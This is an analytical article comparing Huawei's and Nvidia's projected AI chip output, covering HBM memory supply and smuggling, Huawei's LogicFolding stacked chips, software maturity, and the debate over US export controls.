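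SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI appear to disagree about Huawei's output in 2026, mostly because only Epoch AI counts chips with the substitute memory. SemiAnalysis expected output to fall from 805,000 chips to 250,000–300,000 if no more foreign HBM reached China, while Epoch AI expects it to nearly double. But Epoch AI expects only 240,000 chips to use Chinese HBM, almost the same as SemiAnalysis's figure. Its other 1.26 million chips use memory that SemiAnalysis left out. Of these, 750,000 use the substitute and the rest use stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

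In 2025, SemiAnalysis dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei has since found a use for it in prefill. But H100-equivalents don't measure memory speed, so a 950PR counts as much as a 950DT even though the 950PR's memory is less than half as fast.

### Why Epoch AI also reports a gap of 200 times

Epoch AI's total for 2026 gives Nvidia about 25 times as much AI compute as Huawei, but the ratio rises to nearly 200 if Huawei can use only Chinese HBM. The 240,000 Huawei chips counted as having Chinese HBM provide about 0.12 million H100-equivalents, against Nvidia's 23 million. The larger ratio better reflects what China could sustain without foreign memory, although it leaves out the 950PR, whose memory may well be Chinese.

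Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as CXMT and its smaller rival XMC can supply to Huawei, and Nvidia's chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte as Huawei's. Multiplying the two ratios gives a 197-fold gap in compute.

Epoch AI expects this gap to halve by 2028, to about 100 times. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM would shrink to 11 times as CXMT and XMC expand and improve their yields, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte would grow to 9 times as Nvidia moves to its Rubin Ultra chip. Memory and chip performance would then limit Huawei about equally, and more HBM alone would help it less than today.

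The 2028 estimate depends heavily on Rubin Ultra's design. Reports of its memory range from 192 gigabytes to 1 terabyte, and Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. If Nvidia gives each chip more memory, its supply of high-bandwidth memory will be enough for fewer chips, and its lead in total compute will be smaller.

Huawei also looks stronger when Epoch AI measures memory bandwidth, which is more relevant than arithmetic for generating answers. With Chinese HBM alone, the gap is 71 times in 2026 and 32 times in 2028.

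Epoch AI also considered a very optimistic case for 2030, in which China processes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents, or 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Epoch AI calls this calculation rough, partly because it had to guess the specifications of Huawei's 2030 chips.

### How wrong could the estimates be?

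SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI almost agree on Huawei's output in 2025, but their figures are not independent, because Epoch AI's model uses SemiAnalysis's forecasts of CXMT's HBM wafers and of the world's HBM supply. An error in either forecast would carry over. A Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 provides some outside support, although that number was a company plan, not a count. CSIS's figures come from unnamed officials and industry sources, and outsiders cannot check them.

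The figure for Chinese HBM is especially sensitive to timing. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches SemiAnalysis's wafer numbers only at the end of each year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut the 2026 figure by three-quarters. Without them, Huawei's total would rise to about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, or 5.4% of Nvidia's. If CXMT and XMC instead supply no usable HBM in 2026, which seems possible given Downing's report, the total falls to about 760,000, or 3.3%.

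The smuggling figures are the most speculative. Epoch AI looked at the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors that allegedly smuggle HBM to China. It treated any revenue above the usual level as smuggled HBM, converted it to gigabytes at $15 each and assumed that 80% went to Huawei. SemiAnalysis believed in September 2025 that this route had closed.

The assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, or $360 for a 24-gigabyte stack, may also be out of date. Stan reports that a Shenzhen broker told The Information the price of a unit of HBM3E, a recent type, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. If the distributors' prices rose as much, the same revenue would represent less than a tenth as much memory.

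But the method also misses HBM that reaches China by other routes. US rules classify a chip package by its processor, not by the memory attached to it, so one smuggler has Korean HBM bonded to processors too weak for data centres. The smuggler ships the packages to Hong Kong, and couriers carry them into mainland China. Workshops there remove the memory and throw the processors away, though this cracks or warps many of the memory stacks. The Information could not establish how much memory arrives this way.

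Removing all smuggled memory from Epoch AI's estimate would lower Huawei's 2026 total by about 18%. Epoch AI also calculated that if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

Estimates based on peak performance probably overstate Huawei's compute output. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, found that the 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance, compared with 80% based on its specifications. Using the lower figure for the 910Cs reduces Huawei's 2026 total to about 800,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Huawei's less mature software to reduce the performance of its other chips too, but does not estimate by how much.

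The comparison also leaves out other chip companies on both sides, and including them would widen the American lead. McGuire estimated that Cambricon's chips would add 12% to Huawei's compute in his high case for 2025, while Google's would add 34% to Nvidia's.

Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the computing power available to them this way in 2026 at about 1 million H100-equivalents. That is slightly more than Epoch AI expects from all the chips Huawei makes that year.

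## Why do analysts disagree about how serious the threat is?

In their forecasts, the sceptics assume that SMIC cannot fit many more transistors into a square millimetre. In September 2026, Huawei began selling a phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, that works around this limit with a method called LogicFolding. It is the first mass-produced chip to use the method, according to Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026), and Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in its AI chips later.

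He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's chip business, announced LogicFolding in May. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reports her claim that Huawei would make 1.4 nm chips by 2031 without EUV machines. TSMC plans to mass-produce that generation from 2028, so Huawei would be three years behind, compared with about five today.

"1.4 nm" here describes only density, because the transistors themselves would still be 5–7 nm class. Huawei counts every transistor in the stack and divides by the area the stack covers. By this measure, density rose 54%, from 155 million transistors per square millimetre in the 2025 Kirin to 238 million in the 2026 one. Huawei's figures run higher than SemiAnalysis's measurement of N+3, so they are best compared only with each other. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's roadmap reaches 292 million in 2030 and 400 million in 2031. Two full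 layers at the 2025 density would give only 310 million, so reaching 400 million would take a third layer, denser circuits or both.

### How a folded chip works

On a flat chip, signals between distant circuits travel along long wires, which are slow and need extra circuits called buffers to keep the signal moving. Folding places some of the distant circuits above one another, so a very short vertical wire replaces a long horizontal one.

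The solder bumps that join the layers of HBM are too big for this, so Huawei uses hybrid bonding. The factory etches holes through the silicon and fills them with copper to carry power and signals. It polishes the faces of two wafers, lines them up and fuses the copper pads on one directly to those on the other.

The distance between the centres of neighbouring pads, called the pitch, determines how many connections fit. Zafar's *Cut Off From EUV By US Sanctions, Huawei Is Redefining Moore's Law* quotes the chip analyst Ian Cutress as saying that the first commercial hybrid bonding, from TSMC and AMD, had a pitch of 9 microns, and that Huawei's claimed 2 microns would lead the market by a wide margin. A 2-micron pitch allows about 20 times as many connections in the same area as a 9-micron pitch.

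### What the teardown found

Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes how the video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip open. The upper die does the computing and appears to use SMIC's N+3 process. The lower die appears to use the older N+2 process and holds cache (small, fast memory), input/output circuits and clock circuits. About 80,000 vertical connections pass through the lower die, and the clearance around them takes up 8% of its usable area.

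AMD has sold processors with cache on a separate bonded die since 2021. Huawei's design goes further because each major block spans both dies. In the fastest processor core, for example, the cache sits directly beneath the circuits that fetch data from it. But Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, questions how much logic Huawei has stacked, since the lower die is mostly cache and input/output.

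Moving an Ascend chip's cache to a lower die is easier than stacking two layers of arithmetic circuits, because cache runs cooler than logic. The move would free space on the upper die for more arithmetic circuits, but only as much as the cache had occupied.

### Objections to folding

Cutress mainly objects to how Huawei counts density. He compared the folded chip to a three-bedroom bungalow whose owner adds a second storey with three more bedrooms. The plot now has twice as many bedrooms, but the house also took twice as much construction.

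The Kirin's dimensions support his view. According to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese news report on the first photographs of the chip's two dies, each die measures 120.65 mm², while the previous Kirin was a single die of 122 mm². Huawei therefore uses twice as much silicon for about 1.5 times as many transistors. The number of transistors per square millimetre of silicon fell by 23%, partly because the lower die uses an older process. Folding saves space in a phone or a package but worsens a shortage of wafers.

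Heat is harder to remove from stacked chips. Caixin's *Huawei’s Chip Design Vision Faces Reality Check* (2026) cites Intel's stacked Lakefield chip, which appeared in just two consumer products and failed commercially because of heat and cost. He Tingbo answered this objection in a September paper, summarised in Zhou's *Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed* (2026). She argued that engineers had attributed too much of a chip's power use to its transistors and too little to its wires, which folding shortens. She also reported that the folded Kirin runs cooler than its flat predecessor.

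Her numbers are consistent. With 54% more transistors per unit of footprint, the same circuits cover about 35% less area, so they must use at least 35% less power to avoid running hotter. Huawei reports larger savings of 41% in the main processor cores, 58% in graphics and 66% in the AI circuits. But it measured these at equal performance, and running the chip faster would bring the heat back. A phone chip also draws around 10 watts, while an Ascend AI chip draws hundreds.

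Yield is a bigger problem for large chips. If a factory bonds two dies without testing them first, the stack works only if both dies do. Epoch AI calculates that about half the stacks would work with phone-sized dies that yield 70%, but only about 1% with 800 mm² dies. By the same formula, about 12% of stacks of two 400 mm² dies, the size Huawei uses in the 950, would work, which is the same yield as for one unstacked 800 mm² die.

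Ordinary chiplets improve yield because the factory tests the dies and joins only the good ones. Some hybrid bonding machines can do the same, but Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding relies mostly on machines that bond whole wafers before they are cut into dies. In that case, Huawei would lose the yield advantage that made chiplets attractive. Huawei has put the 9050 Pro only in its most expensive phones, and one Chinese commentator quoted by 凤凰网 took this as a sign that few finished stacks work.

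Others object that Huawei has invented little. Dan Hutcheson, vice chair of TechInsights, wrote in the firm's *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* that Huawei had "simply rebranded advanced packaging", and that cost and heat had held back logic stacking for five decades. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said the industry had been stacking chips for a decade. Whether the idea is new matters for Huawei's reputation but little for export controls, which are weaker if China can copy an old idea at scale. Hutcheson still thought that China's chip-design software, whose quality outsiders do not know, could become "a major disruptive force".

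Huawei also trails Nvidia on timing. Its roadmap has no folded Ascend until the 990 in 2030, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman chip to stack logic in 2028 on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. If both of Feynman's layers use that process, it would fit more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint. The unfolded Ascend 970, also due in 2028, would fit about 137 million.

### The case for taking it seriously

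The research firm Bernstein called the 9050 Pro an underestimated breakthrough, according to 凤凰网. It said Huawei had cut Apple's lead in phone chips from about four years to three, though yield and heat still needed work. That is a large gain for one generation without a new manufacturing process, but Apple's lead in phones is weak evidence about Nvidia's lead in AI chips. Qualcomm, the American phone-chip designer, also seems to see value in Huawei's LogicFolding. Downing cites a Bloomberg report that Qualcomm will license the patents.

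China can also buy most of the bonding machines. According to Epoch AI, these are enough for the two-layer stage that Huawei has reached, while the controlled tools matter most for better yields and for a third layer. Chinese suppliers are working on replacements, and the toolmaker Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026. The controls also cover the step of filling connections with copper, but the 80,000 copper-filled connections in the Kirin suggest that Huawei's manufacturers already have some way to do it.

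Huawei may also move faster than its roadmap. In December 2025, McGuire expected no Huawei chip to beat Nvidia's H200 until the Ascend 960 arrived in late 2027. Huawei has since brought the first version of the 960 forward by three quarters, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). But at the event where it announced the change, Huawei admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

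### What each analyst concludes

McGuire sees Huawei's weakness as "evidence that the controls are working". His argument is about how many chips Huawei can make, not about any flaw in its large systems. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he said that government analysts had assumed Huawei could link its chips without losing any performance. He calculated that Huawei would need about 200 million chips to match Nvidia in 2027, which would take 11 million wafers, even if 30% of dies and 75% of packages worked. SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to have capacity for about 80,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2027, or just under a million a year.

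Allen, of CSIS, thinks export controls can only slow Huawei and SMIC. He took SMIC's target of 50,000 wafers a month seriously, and SemiAnalysis's estimate for the end of 2025 was close, at 45,000. On this view, a wide gap today shows how long the controls have delayed China, but is weaker evidence of whether it will eventually become self-sufficient.

SemiAnalysis doubts that Huawei can get enough memory, but it is more worried than McGuire about how many logic dies China could make. It estimated that SMIC could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used its advanced lines for nothing else, and said Huawei was building its own factories, some of them outside the export controls. At the yields CSIS reported, 80,000 wafers a month would provide enough dies for about 5.8 million finished 910Cs a year, equivalent to about 4.6 million H100s, or a fifth of Nvidia's expected output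 in 2026. Making that many would take far more HBM than China can produce and leave no wafers for phones.

SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, blames weak enforcement for much of China's capacity. In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, he criticised Washington for signalling the HBM ban nine months ahead, which gave Huawei time to stockpile. He also said that American measuring tools for chip factories were "barely controlled", and that officials did not treat the toolmaker SiCarrier as part of Huawei even though it clearly was.

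Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, but leaves open what happens after that. Huawei could catch up if it beat Nvidia at stacking, fixed its software, got access to a leading manufacturing process and greatly increased production, but Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that all four will happen by 2030.

### Nvidia's output or China's needs?

McGuire and Epoch AI both measure Huawei against Nvidia, but Nvidia supplies much of the world. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, asked McGuire in their interview whether this was the right comparison. McGuire called the question fair and accepted that China might make a single company a real competitor by concentrating its chips there. But he expected China's own demand to grow faster than Huawei's output.

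How serious the threat looks depends heavily on what Huawei's output is compared with. Huawei's 2026 output, as estimated by Epoch AI, is under 4% of Nvidia's but about three times the computing power of xAI's Colossus, the largest AI data centre in operation when McGuire wrote in December 2025. That could be enough for one or two serious Chinese developers, at least for a while. McGuire notes that the compute used to train the most advanced models has grown about 4.2-fold a year, and Huawei's production is growing much more slowly.

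Huawei is still falling short by the second yardstick. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that Huawei had put off global sales of its AI chips because it could not meet demand in China. McGuire had predicted this. The delay also shows that Chinese companies want the chips, even though they are weaker than Nvidia's.

How serious the threat looks also depends on the time horizon. McGuire's figures stop at 2027, before any Ascend chip uses LogicFolding, and Huawei's most ambitious target is for 2031. A government can disregard LogicFolding if it expects the next two or three years to decide the AI competition. If it expects a longer contest, it has to consider whether to tighten controls on bonding tools now, while Huawei is still learning the technique on phone chips.

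### How good is Huawei's software?

The sharpest factual disagreement is about CANN, the software developers use to program Ascend chips. Epoch AI puts it years behind CUDA, Nvidia's equivalent. Epoch's main example is DeepSeek's failed attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. Shan and Patel, writing for SemiAnalysis in October 2026, called Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and expected DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028.

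Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between training a model and running one. The R2 failure was in training, while DeepSeek's recent successes are in inference, or serving a finished model to users. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*, reports that DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950s, along with figures from two hours of operation on 1 December. Each card brought in about 118 yuan an hour. At that rate, a card costing 250,000 yuan, the recent price of a 950DT, would earn back its price in about three months, not counting electricity, servers and idle time. DeepSeek chose which two hours to publish, but the figures come from serving real customers.

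The hardware has also changed. Unlike earlier Ascend chips, the 950 supports CUDA's programming style, and Chinese technology firms were much happier with it for that reason, according to a Reuters report quoted by Wccftech. However, DeepSeek has unusually skilled engineers, so its results may not carry over to an ordinary company. The newer evidence favours SemiAnalysis on inference at a leading Chinese laboratory, but Epoch AI's caution about training still seems right.

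Software can greatly affect how much AI chips produce. Epoch AI cites a test in which one Nvidia system produced almost five times as much text per chip with one inference program as with another. If Huawei's software improved that much and Nvidia's didn't improve, the 25-fold gap in total compute would amount to about a 5-fold gap in output. Nvidia's customers can improve their software too, so Huawei would probably gain much less ground than that.

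### Should Nvidia sell to China?

In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, partly out of concern that Huawei was becoming a serious rival. McGuire disputed this, arguing that selling 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically in a year until at least 2028. In peak computing performance, those chips would equal about 3 million H100s, more than three times what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026.

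Someone who accepts these figures can still favour selling Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI describes how a shortage of Nvidia chips could help Huawei in the long run. Chinese laboratories have to use Ascends and find the faults in CANN, and Huawei then fixes them and learns what its next chip needs. Selling Nvidia chips would weaken that cycle. There is some sign that the cycle has begun. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Ascend and CANN, and that Huang put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at zero.

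However, Huawei already sells every chip it can make, so Nvidia's sales would not reduce the number of Ascends in use for now. They would mainly affect which software Chinese engineers write for. The decision depends on whether a large amount of computing power today is worth more to China than a few years of practice with Huawei's software, which none of the production estimates measure.

Patel, by contrast, thought Washington should have stopped sales of chipmaking equipment before banning the weakened H20, though he accepted that the ban might have been necessary. Instead, Nvidia lost revenue while SMIC and CXMT kept buying the machines they needed to replace its chips.

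### The analysts' interests

Nvidia gains if Washington believes that Huawei is catching up, because that is the best argument for letting Nvidia sell in China. Huang has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. McGuire traces such claims to a policy of allowing exports to China only of chips slightly better than China's best, which gives American companies a reason to exaggerate what Chinese chips can do. But Huang also said that LogicFolding was no threat to TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, so he does not talk up every Chinese advance.

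McGuire has a stake in the controls. He worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden, whose administration wrote many of the controls, and he now argues that they succeeded. SemiAnalysis and TechInsights sell research to the chip industry, and Bernstein sells it to investors. Huawei benefits when people believe the controls have failed, and so do its partners' shareholders. SMIC's shares rose more than 18% after He Tingbo's announcement in May.

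These interests are reasons to check the claims, some of which are easier to check than others. McGuire took his chip specifications from the companies' roadmaps and listed his production assumptions, so anyone can redo his calculations. Laboratories have confirmed that Huawei's folded chip exists and measured its dies, but Huawei is still the only source for the chip's yield and most of its power savings.
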